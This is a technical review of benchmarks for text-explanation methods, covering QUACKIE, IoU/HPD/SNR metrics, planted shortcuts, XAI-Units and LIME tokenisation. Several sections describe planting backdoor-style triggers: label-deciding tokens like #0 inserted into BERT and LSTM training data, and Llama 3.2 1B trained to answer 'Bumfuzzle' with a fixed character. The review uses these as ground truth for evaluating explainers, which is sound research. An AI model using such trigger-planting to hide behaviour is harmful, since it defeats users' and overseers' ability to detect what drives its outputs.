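If the explainer selects one sentence, IoU is either 1 or 0, and the average over many passages is the fraction in which it selected the right sentence. In the example, summing the word scores selects sentence 3, so IoU is 1, while taking the maximum selects sentence 1, so IoU is 0.

HPD, for Highest Precision for Detection, gives partial credit for a near miss. If the answer sentence has rank $r$ in the explainer's ordering, then

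$$\text{HPD} = \frac{1}{r}.$$

The paper's formula minimises $1/k$ over all lists of the top $k$ sentences that include the answer sentence. Taken literally, the formula would give every explainer a score of one divided by the number of sentences, but the accompanying text makes clear that $k$ should be the rank of the answer sentence. HPD is then 1 with sums and 1/2 with maxima.

SNR, a signal-to-noise ratio, measures how far the answer sentence stands out from the others. With $s_{GT}$ for its score and $s_{\setminus GT}$ for the scores of all other sentences,

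$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\bigl(s_{GT} - \text{mean}(s_{\setminus GT})\bigr)^2}{\text{std}(s_{\setminus GT})^2}.$$

The other four sentences score 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 under either rule, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The SNR is therefore $(0.45/0.15)^2 = 9$ with sums and $(0.15/0.15)^2 = 1$ with maxima.

Because the numerator is squared, SNR is the same for a score below the mean as for one equally far above it. If the explainer had given sentence 3 a score of −0.3, the sentence would rank last, with an IoU of 0 and an HPD of 1/5. But −0.3 is also 0.45 away from the mean, so SNR would still be 9.

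### Results

This table gives the IoU, in percent, on SQuAD 2.0. Queries are runs of the classifier on altered inputs for one explanation.

| Explainer | Queries | Classif, sum | Classif, maximum | QA, sum | QA, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 24.64 | – | 25.38 | – |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 34.06 | 38.47 | 35.36 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 57.86 | 69.90 | 68.30 |
| SHAP | 10 | 30.48 | 29.69 | 32.90 | 30.81 |
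| SHAP | 100 | 54.85 | 52.45 | 65.92 | 62.34 |
| Saliency | – | 74.74 | 66.27 | 91.12 | 80.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 66.73 | 62.73 | 85.93 | 87.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 5 | 60.98 | 59.48 | 91.28 | 82.16 |

Random ordering finds the answer sentence about a quarter of the time. Passages average 5.3 sentences, but the rate is higher than one in 5.3 because guessing is much easier in short passages.

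With 10 queries, SHAP is only a few points better than chance. LIME and SHAP both improve a great deal with 100 queries, but they remain well behind saliency, the simplest of the gradient methods. Rychener and colleagues were surprised that SmoothGrad improved little on saliency. With Classif and summed scores, SmoothGrad was almost 14 points worse than saliency.

QUACKIE runs LIME with at most 100 queries, which is 2% of the default 5,000. With 100 queries, LIME took around 10 hours for one classifier on SQuAD 2.0, on half of a Tesla K80 graphics processor. Fifty times as many queries would take about three weeks, and with two classifiers and five test sets the total comes to roughly the 200 days that QUACKIE estimates. The published LIME scores were still rising steeply between 10 and 100 queries.

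Rychener and colleagues advise practitioners to use a model's internals when they have access to them. The results support this advice for choosing between saliency and a word-level LIME with 100 queries, but they do not show that a method without access must do worse. GUTEK, the sentence-level explainer from the companion paper, scored 88.55 on Classif and 90.53 on QA with only 10 queries and no access to the internals. Rychener and colleagues add that it also beat LIME with 1,000 queries on a random subset.

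Summing worked better than taking the maximum in 13 of the 14 comparisons in the table. Over all five test sets, it worked better in 63 of 70, including all 40 comparisons for LIME and SHAP. The exceptions were integrated gradients on QA, where the maximum was better on all five test sets, and SmoothGrad on Classif for New Wiki and Amazon. The difference between summing and taking the maximum was more than 10 points for saliency on QA, but only 0.18 for LIME with 100 queries on Classif.

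The rule affects LIME's HPD more, lowering it on Classif from 66.50 with sums to 63.74 with maxima. This is probably because LIME and SHAP used the Lasso here, which gives many words a score of exactly zero. A sentence with at least one such word can't have a maximum below zero, so a large number of sentences tie at zero, and the ranking among them is arbitrary. With 10 queries and maxima, SHAP's IoU on Classif was above chance (29.69 against 24.64), but its HPD was below chance (37.74 against 40.28). This would fit a ranking that places the answer sentence low in such ties.

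Summing the scores found answer sentences more often on QUACKIE, but that does not make it correct in general, because a long sentence can get a high total from many small scores.

### A measure that does not separate good from bad

On Classif, saliency has an SNR of 37.29, compared with 37.70 for random scores, but by IoU it finds the answer sentence three times as often as random scores do. On QA, where saliency is right for 91% of passages, its SNR is 39.92, compared with 37.34 for random scores.

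SNR can move in the opposite direction from the other measures. When SHAP with summed scores went from 10 to 100 queries on Classif, its IoU rose from 30.48 to 54.85, but its SNR fell from 73.24 to 42.27. On SQuAD 2.0, LIME with maxima on QA had the highest SNR, 176.07, although LIME with sums found more answer sentences and had an SNR of only 40.91.

The zeros from the Lasso probably explain much of this. If most sentences score close to zero, the standard deviation in the denominator is tiny, and the ratio is huge whenever the answer sentence's score is not also close to zero. Rychener and colleagues point out that shrinking the differences among the unimportant sentences after the fact could raise SNR. They also omit cases where the noise cannot be estimated. If an explainer gives the answer sentence 1 and every other sentence 0, as the measure should reward, the noise is zero and the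 case is left out of the average.

The random baseline's published average SNR of 37.70 is also impossible under the method described. The baseline gives sentences evenly spaced scores in random order. A passage needs at least three sentences to have any noise, and by the formula above, evenly spaced scores cannot then produce an SNR higher than 9. Either the baseline or the calculation must therefore differ from its description. Rychener and colleagues treat SNR as a secondary measure, and it seems safer to ignore it.

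### Does the classifier need the answer sentence?

IoU and HPD are only as reliable as the assumption by Rychener and colleagues that a classifier that succeeds at the task must base its prediction on the answer sentence. They anticipate the objection that this is a claim about what a classifier should do, the mistake that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. They reply that one sentence is usually enough to find the answer, and that without it the question can no longer be answered, so the prediction should change.

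There is good evidence that one sentence is usually enough. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required reasoning over several sentences, which leaves the 86.4% that Rychener and colleagues cite. The mill passage would be in the 13.6%, because a reader needs sentence 1 to know whose wheels "its two wheels" were. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, independently checked 50 questions and found that a single sentence was enough for 92% of the answerable ones. They also found that a question-answering system trained and tested on answer sentences alone did slightly better than the same system with whole passages (an F1 of 85.1 against 83.1).

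Rychener and colleagues separately tested whether the classifiers need the sentence by deleting text, as in the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. The average outputs on SQuAD 2.0 were as follows.

| Text given to the classifier | Classif | QA |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answer sentence removed | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Answer sentence alone | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Removing the answer sentence lowers the output by 0.62 for Classif and 0.70 for QA, while removing everything else lowers it by only 0.03 and 0.04. Rychener and colleagues conclude that the answer sentences are both necessary and sufficient for the predictions.

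The averages do not support the first half of that conclusion. Classif's outputs are so extreme that, as they note, each change in probability is practically either 0 or 1. An average fall of 0.62 then means that about 62% of the predictions switched to "unanswerable" and about 38% did not change. In more than a third of cases, the classifier finds the question answerable whether or not the answer is there. The share is 32% on the newspaper articles and 46% on the Reddit posts. (QA's outputs are less extreme, so its average of 0.24 cannot be converted into a share in the same way.)

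A prediction could stay unchanged for several reasons. The passage may state the answer twice, so the marked sentence is good evidence but not the only evidence. Or the classifier may never have relied on the right answer. In the mill passage, sentence 2 names another river. A system that extracts "the River Wend" has the wrong answer, but it still correctly outputs "answerable", so the case counts as a true positive. The system's evidence was sentence 2, yet QUACKIE would mark an explainer wrong for reporting that sentence. For QA, at least, one could filter out such cases by checking that the extracted answer comes from the marked sentence.

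The training data may contribute too. According to Asai and Choi, the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 typically involve a changed name, an invented entity or a contradiction of the passage. A classifier can learn to detect such mismatches without learning to check that an answer is present. If we delete sentence 3 from the mill passage, the remaining text still mentions a river and contains nothing that conflicts with the question. Classif also misclassifies roughly a quarter of unanswerable questions, even though it was trained to reject questions of this kind.

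Part of the evidence may also lie in the question, which no explainer in QUACKIE can highlight because it is fixed. Asai and Choi's classifier, trained on the questions alone, predicted whether SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable with 63.0% accuracy, against 50.0% by chance. The question is weak evidence compared with the passage, since a strong system that sees both reaches 94.1%, but it could change some close decisions.

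So the answer sentence is often not necessary. But the benchmark only needs the answer sentence to matter more than any other sentence, and this is better supported. GUTEK ranked the answer sentence first in 88.55% of Classif's cases. Even if it did so in all of the 62% where the prediction switched, it must also have done so in about 70% of the others. The answer sentence therefore still had the largest estimated effect in most cases where the prediction did not change, perhaps because removing it lowered the output very slightly or because removing it together with another sentence changed the prediction. This argument uses an explainer to check the test for explainers, so it is suggestive at best.

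Restricting the benchmark to cases where removing the answer sentence changes the prediction would make the ground truth much more reliable, but it would also favour explainers that delete sentences, a problem that also affects comprehensiveness. On the full set, large differences in IoU are probably meaningful, but a difference of two or three points between methods scoring near 90 is weak evidence that one is more faithful, because nobody knows what a perfectly faithful explainer would score.

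### Finding the answer without the classifier

Random ordering is also a weak baseline for this task. Min and colleagues used TF-IDF to rank the sentences of SQuAD passages by how many words and phrases they shared with the question, giving more weight to rare ones. The top sentence contained the answer 81.2% of the time. This method uses no classifier, so it cannot explain one. But it would probably score around 80 on QUACKIE, since the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come from the original SQuAD. That is higher than the scores of LIME and SHAP with 100 queries on either classifier, and of every gradient method on Classif.

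This limits what QUACKIE can show about a new explainer. An explainer that uses the question directly, or has learned from examples to locate answers, could score near the top without describing the classifier at all. The problem does not discredit the scores of LIME and SHAP, which can locate the answer only through the classifier's outputs.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a model's prediction from information relevant to the question, and aims to find the latter. Its method applies to "System One" models, which are fast classifiers built from language models. A linear formula is trained to predict, from a model's attention weights, how much the model's output would fall if a given sentence or table row were removed. Across seven datasets with human-marked evidence, the formula found that evidence more often than actually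 removing each piece and measuring the fall did, even though it was trained only on such measurements.

The two approaches performed about equally well where removing one piece changed the prediction substantially. Cheng and colleagues trace their method's advantage to other cases, such as passages with duplicate evidence and questions that the model answered without relying on the passage. Their method also finds the marked evidence when the model's answer is wrong. This is very useful for checking a claim against its source, but it can be misleading as an account of the model's decision, because a faithful explanation should not single out a sentence in a passage that the model did not rely on. QUACKIE excludes wrong answers, but the 38% of Classif's predictions that stay the same after removal pose the same problem, and a higher score on them may mean a less faithful explanation.

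### Newer models and an older test

Rychener and colleagues assumed a classifier that reasons only from the text, which complicates reusing their construction with current language models. A large language model has already learned in training, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero if the model would have given the same answer without it. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the parts of a context before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that gives the model some of the information in advance. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

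QUACKIE asks whether the passage contains the answer. This should reduce the problem compared with asking for the answer itself, because knowing the capital of France does not reveal whether a passage mentions it. But a model may not distinguish between the two questions. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should repeat the deletion test for each new model, since the figures for Classif and QA don't apply to other models.

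*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) had already taken ground truth from a rule of grammar, although Rychener and colleagues believed that QUACKIE was the first approach to offer unbiased ground truth for rationales. In the earlier paper, neural networks read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. The subject determines which, and software had already labelled the subject's position in each sentence. Because the ground truth is a single word, the test can catch an explainer that finds the right region but the wrong word, an advantage over QUACKIE. As with QUACKIE, though, the classifier may not rely on the labelled text. In "the keys to the cabinets are", a network that looks at "cabinets" instead of "keys" also predicts the plural.

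## Evidence planted in the data or written into the classifier

In most of the tests above, a classifier could reach the right answer without using the marked evidence. A researcher who controls the training data can largely prevent this by adding a cue that determines the label and ensuring that nothing else in the text predicts it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) proposed changing existing datasets in this way and found several faults in saliency maps, rationales and attention. Its experiments mainly used images, but one tested whether attention points to words with a known correlation to the label.

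*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents a full procedure for text, designed with debugging in mind. Film-review classifiers built on BERT, a widely used neural language model, can learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and a developer would want an explanation to reveal this. But explanation methods can produce conflicting results. In one review sentence, a gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between.

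### Planting a cue

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a kind of shortcut to test, and some artificial tokens that never occur in the dataset, such as #0 and #1.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy as the tokens dictate, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
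4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut, to check that the first classifier obeys it and that the second can't guess the label.
5. Run the explainers on the first classifier and check whether they rank the planted tokens above all others.

If #0 stands for "negative", for example, a copy of a glowing review with #0 somewhere in the middle gets the label "negative".

Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, the token #0 or #1 determines the label by itself. In the token-in-context shortcut, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third artificial token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, #0 and #1 both appear, and the one that comes first determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted lone tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels. A lone token therefore doesn't predict the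 label, and the classifier is less likely to treat every text with an artificial token as a special case.

They planted these shortcuts in three datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (full film reviews, about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). For each of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one token at a time.

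Both networks passed the check. On texts with a planted shortcut, their accuracy was never below 99.7%, while the classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. Because the planted labels are unrelated to the original text, the shortcut conflicts with the original label in about half of the cases. Even if all their errors fell in that half, the two networks followed the shortcut in more than 99% of the conflicts. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so they remained usable.

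The check shows which tokens decide the predicted class, a much finer unit than QUACKIE's sentences. It doesn't rule out an effect of the other words on the score. In a gloomy review with a token that signals "negative", the gloomy words may also raise that label's probability. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the cue reversed the original label, so that any effect of the other words would tend to oppose the cue's, and got very similar results.

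### Which explainers find the planted tokens

If $k$ is the number of planted tokens in a text (1 or 2), precision is the share of them among the explainer's $k$ highest-ranked tokens, averaged over all test texts $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}.$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If an explainer ranks #0 first and #1 fifteenth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 15. The table gives precision on two of the datasets. Random scores get a precision of 0.1 or less.

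| Classifier | Explainer and setting | SST2, single | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean of vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
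| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient, length of vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
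| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the plain gradient works almost perfectly if a token's score is the length of its gradient vector. If the score is the mean of the vector's entries, positive and negative entries can cancel, and precision drops to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues attribute another team's result of 12–13% on single tokens planted in SST2 to this averaging. For the LSTM, scoring by vector length usually identifies a single token in film reviews but only about half of the tokens in a pair. On Toxicity, its precision is 0.37 even for single tokens.

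Integrated gradients depend heavily on the choice of neutral baseline. In tests on BERT with a single token planted in IMDB reviews, the token's mean rank was 1 with the mask token as the baseline (a filler used in BERT's original training), 105 with a vector of zeros, and 120 with the token that pads short texts. With the zero baseline, the planted token came first in 59% of reviews, so its average rank in the others must have been about 255. This suggests that the method often gave the decisive token a strongly negative score. With the mask-token baseline, explaining the probability instead of the raw score it is computed from moved the mean rank from 1 to 17. Using ten times as many steps along the path from the baseline changed little.

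LIME found single tokens reliably with 3,000 altered texts and almost as reliably with 1,000, but it was less reliable with pairs. When it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token, its precision for BERT on Toxicity fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.59 for a token in context, which had a mean rank of 77. For BERT on SST2, switching to the mask token lowered precision on the token in context from 0.88 to 0.62, and deleting the words lowered it to 0.63. For the LSTM on Toxicity, however, deleting words raised precision on the same kind of shortcut from 0.85 to 0.96.

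The experiments did not include SHAP, and each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Someone who tested only single tokens on the LSTM would conclude that integrated gradients with a zero baseline were almost perfect, and would be badly misled about BERT.

### When several parts of the text are responsible

High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier uses both tokens of a two-token shortcut. Every test text for the token in context contains the third artificial token, so a classifier that ignored this token and looked only for #0 or #1 would still score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data discourage such a classifier, but neither accuracy test includes texts with lone tokens. If a classifier did ignore the third token, an explainer that correctly ranked it near the bottom would get a precision of only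 0.5. BERT seems unlikely to ignore it, because the gradient ranks both tokens at the top, but the gradient is itself an explainer. A better check would be to insert each token alone into new texts and confirm that the predictions stay the same.

In an online catalogue of evaluation methods, the German research centre DFKI treats synthetic data as a test of faithfulness only if the data permit a single valid rationale, and notes that this condition does not always hold. Precision works when two tokens are both necessary, because it only requires both to rank at the top. It would work poorly when two cues are each sufficient, because a classifier could label every text correctly using only one of them.

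Even when a model always responds to a planted word as trained, that doesn't determine how large the word's score should be. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to respond with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to respond normally otherwise. The mildly trained version solved 50.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 49.8% for the original model, while the aggressively trained version solved only 8.0%. Both responded to the trigger word as trained in 100% of tests. The table gives, roughly, the share of the positive scores that each explainer assigned to the trigger word.

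| Explainer | Mildly trained model | Aggressively trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The explainers rank in the same order on both models, which supports using the test to compare them. But the simplest method gives the trigger word a share of 1.000 in one model and 0.078 in the other, although the trigger works equally well in both. The mildly trained model's output may also have depended on other parts of the prompt, in which case a low share is correct. Or the explainers may work worse on a model that still has its general abilities. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and the explainers look respectable only on the more heavily trained model, which few people would want to use.

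### Cues that look more natural

A planted token such as #0 is unusually easy to find because it does not occur in ordinary text and, in the single-token case, completely determines the label. A program that ignored the classifier and always picked the rarest tokens in a text would achieve perfect precision, much as a program that matched sentences to the question could do well on QUACKIE.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, set out what a more realistic cue, or decoy, should look like. They describe a decoy by its coverage and its productivity. Coverage is the share of texts that contain it, and productivity is the share of those texts that have the most common label among them:

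$$c_d = \frac{|X^d|}{|X|}, \qquad p_d = \frac{\max_{c}\,|\{x \in X^d : y(x) = c\}|}{|X^d|},$$

where $X$ is the dataset, $X^d$ the texts with the decoy, and $y(x)$ the label of text $x$. A decoy with low coverage or low productivity may never affect the classifier, because other words predict the label better. Whether a classifier can learn a decoy also depends on its design: one that ignores word order can't learn a decoy based on word positions.

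Idahl and colleagues also want decoys to be natural. In an earlier dataset, researchers had inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, producing sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". A person who read a few of these would notice the problem without an explainer. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence containing "movie", so that the word appeared only in positive sentences and every remaining sentence was one that somebody had written. Their decoy has a productivity of 1 and a coverage below 3.3%, compared with a coverage of about 17% for the shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues.

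On test sentences containing "movie", a BERT classifier trained on this data was right only 47.5% of the time. The decoy did damage, but this is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on "movie" than a test with planted labels would give. The classifier may call a sentence positive because of "movie" alone, or because of "movie" together with other words that the deletions made look positive. Adding the word to negative sentences and removing it from positive ones would help to separate these possibilities, though some of the edited sentences would be awkward. In general, it is harder to prove that a classifier relies on a natural cue when the cue stands out less from the rest of the text.

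Low coverage also changes what counts as a useful explainer. Most studies show people only texts that contain the cue. A developer who doesn't know about the cue has to find such a text first, and at 3.3% coverage would need to look at about 90 randomly chosen explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Idahl and colleagues did not compare explainers, so we don't know how much this would change the ranking.

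*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* joined passages of ordinary text from documents of different classes. If a classifier assigns such a hybrid to the class "baseball", the word with the highest score in the explanation should come from the baseball passage. The origin of every word is certain, but the ground truth only identifies whole passages, so any word in the baseball passage counts as a hit. The test is also unreliable if a passage from another class contains evidence for baseball, or if the classifier behaves oddly on a text that changes subject in the middle.

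Here too, results depended on the network. For hybrids made from newsgroup posts, a gradient method hit the right passage 25% of the time with an LSTM and 79% of the time with a convolutional network, which processes short windows of words. On posts with evidence marked by hand, the figures were 7% and 74%. On hybrids of Yelp reviews, the two networks were almost equal, at 67% and 68%. The same paper introduced a version of LIME that runs the classifier on short stretches of the document, instead of on the whole document with scattered words missing, and then fits a linear surrogate as usual. Neighbouring words stay together, so a phrase like "not good" often reaches the classifier intact.

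*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary gendered words as the planted evidence. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and writes each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, which the classifier has to tell apart. In one dataset, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In a second, all the gendered words change, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle". The other words are the same in all three versions and can't predict the label, so the changed words are the ground truth.

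A classifier doesn't need all of them, since "He" is enough without "his". Wilming and colleagues therefore use a measure called mass accuracy, which does not penalise an explainer for leaving some of the marked words out. They rescale the scores so that none is negative and they sum to 1, and then add up the scores of the marked words. If a four-word sentence has two marked words and the explainer gives them 0.9 and 0, with 0.1 for one of the others, mass accuracy is 0.9. (BERT splits some words into pieces, and the benchmark sums the scores of the pieces before comparing them with the marks.)

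The guarantee covers only the data, and BERT has also learned from other text. It may associate a name or an occupation with women even though the word appears equally often in all three versions. For one sentence, a gradient method gave a high score to "she" with one version of BERT and to "Bella" with another. If the second version used the name, its explanation was faithful but still lost points on the benchmark. Wilming and colleagues accept this. They define correctness as highlighting words that are statistically associated with the label, and they interpret low scores partly as a sign of gender bias left over from pretraining. They concede that a developer can't distinguish such bias from other artifacts.

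Integrated gradients scored highest for every version of BERT, with LIME and a gradient-based relative of SHAP also among the best. None of them matched a baseline that scored each word by its covariance with the label, without using the classifier. Explanations of a small network trained only on the gendered sentences were clearly better than those of BERT. One would expect this if BERT did use other words, though the two networks differ in more than their training data.

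### Rules written into the classifier

We can never be certain what a trained network has learned, so *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) uses four LSTMs with every weight set by hand. Their tasks come from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. Some of the LSTMs keep running counts, and others imitate a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. All four solve their tasks perfectly, but all five attribution methods tested produced heatmaps that did not match the expected explanations.

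The mechanism here is known exactly, down to the single symbol, but the evaluator still has to decide what explanation to expect from it. Suppose the rule is that a string must contain more a's than b's. In "aab", removing either "a" changes the answer. In "aaab", removing any one "a" changes nothing, even though the a's are the reason for the answer. Equal scores for the a's seem sensible in both cases, but the rule doesn't determine whether the scores in "aaab" should be large or zero.

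Lee and colleagues had to make such decisions explicitly. Besides the language model with a trigger word, XAI-Units contains networks for tables of numbers, each built by hand to show one kind of behaviour. For a network that computes a plain weighted sum, all seven explainers they tested were exact or nearly so. In a more interesting network, one feature cancels another, much as "not" might cancel "good". For example, the first feature alone might raise the output from 0 to 1, while the canceller alone does nothing and the output with both is 0.

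| Way of scoring | Feature | Canceller |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth in XAI-Units | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| LIME with its default weights | about 0 | about −1 |
| Gradient methods | 0 | 0 |

The ground truth comes from removing the canceller first, which raises the output from 0 to 1, and then removing the feature, which lowers it again. The Shapley values and LIME's coefficients are calculated as they were for "not good". Gradient methods give zero because the cancellation makes the network's gradients zero. This makes four different answers for a network we understand completely. An explainer that computed exact Shapley values would be wrong by this benchmark, although in practice an estimate of them came closest of the seven.

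Joint responsibility is easier to assign when the features are interchangeable. XAI-Units includes networks that compute AND (the output is 1 if all features are true, otherwise −1) and OR (1 if at least one is true, otherwise −1). If all ten features are true, removing one flips the output for AND but doesn't change it for OR. In both cases, Lee and colleagues divide the total change of 2 equally, giving each feature 0.2. By symmetry, the Shapley values are the same. But KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of about 0.35 on both networks, compared with 0.01 for Shapley values from sampled orders. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so the difference probably comes from how they estimate it. The benchmark provides no ground truth for more complicated formulas because they have no obvious reference input for comparison.

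Exact answers also help find bugs, such as one in the popular software library Captum that a test on human rationales would hardly have revealed. Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where the correct result was zero. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When they applied the step as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error disappeared.

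They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, and most explainers did worse on those. Trained networks may be harder to explain, but these networks reproduced the rules imperfectly, so some of the apparent error may come from comparing a correct explanation with a rule the network had not quite learned.

### Measuring the truth on a trained model

A third way is to keep the trained classifier and measure how each part of the input affects its output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a part's true importance as the fall in the classifier's output when that part is removed, the same difference that comprehensiveness measures for a rationale. The ground truth then describes the trained model, whether or not it has learned the intended rule. The framework builds on an earlier set of artificial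 bird pictures, whose training data include birds without wings or beaks so that missing parts are not unusual for the classifier. It covers black-and-white images, time series and tables, but not text.

No explainer did well on all three. The best result was a similarity of 0.98 (out of 1) for the plain gradient on tables, where LIME reached 0.56. This gap reflects the definition of "removing" a feature more than the quality of the explainers. For tables, removing a feature means lowering it by one step on a scale of 100, and a gradient measures almost exactly the effect of such a small step. LIME replaced features with zero, so it measured the effect of a different change. Comprehensiveness also favours some explainers in this way.

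The time series results are relevant to the choice of perturbation unit. KernelSHAP, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, had a similarity of 0.007. RISE, which masks smooth stretches of the series, reached 0.522. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because neighbouring time steps depend on each other, and that a simplified set of reference inputs may also have lowered its score.

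They describe an alternative from earlier work by Guidotti, who wrote classifiers as explicit rules instead of training them. They object that such classifiers can test only model-agnostic methods. That limit doesn't affect LIME and SHAP, and a rule such as "negative if the text contains 'refund'" would be a very easy way to check whether an implementation works at all. It would provide little evidence of how the methods behave on a large neural network.

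Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used SHAP to score internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small instead of words. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, which converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier then predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and nobody knows in advance which of them should matter for a given sentence.

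Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one controlled edit. For removals, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word. For insertions, they added "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. They treated the features whose activation changed between the two versions as the known answer, which a good explainer should rank above randomly chosen other features. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

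| Scores | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| Weights of the sentiment classifier | 0.503 | 0.610 |

SHAP was near chance for removals and considerably better for insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They suspect that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect.

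The edits did not always have the effect that the test presupposes. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of the removal pairs and 70% of the insertion pairs, so the assumption failed in roughly a quarter of cases. The difference between the two edits may also have a simpler explanation. The experiment reads the features only at the last token of the sentence. An inserted word always stands right before the end, in the same phrase, while a deleted word may have stood anywhere. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, found the changed features just as well as the scores for the individual sentence. A fairer comparison would add the final "it was" clause to a set of sentences and then delete it from the same sentences.

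## How the software cuts text into characters, tokens and words

Every LIME or SHAP result in the tests above depended partly on which pieces of the input the explainer removed. Few users choose those pieces themselves. Most accept the units their software library produces by default. The two main libraries have different defaults, so comparing LIME with SHAP often also means comparing whole words with fragments of words.

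### LIME's settings

Four settings in LIME's current documentation determine what the units are and what happens when LIME removes one.

LIME splits text at every match of its splitting expression, which is `\W+` by default. This pattern matches any run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. LIME treats the pieces between matches as words and can remove them, but it always keeps spaces and punctuation. Apostrophes also split words, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". A user who wants other units, such as sentences, can supply a different pattern or a function that returns a list of pieces.

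LIME removes all occurrences of a word together because its bag-of-words option (`bow`) is on by default. It matches words exactly, so "Good" and "good" are separate units, but the "t" in "isn't" and the "t" in "can't" are the same unit. An explanation can therefore contain one score for "t" that combines two unrelated negations.

With the switch off, each occurrence is a separate unit. According to the documentation, users should turn it off only if the classifier uses word order or if they want character units. Neural language models use word order, so by this advice the default is wrong for BERT and most of the other classifiers discussed here. DIANNA, an explanation toolkit that runs LIME internally, turns the switch off by default (*Source code for lime_text*).

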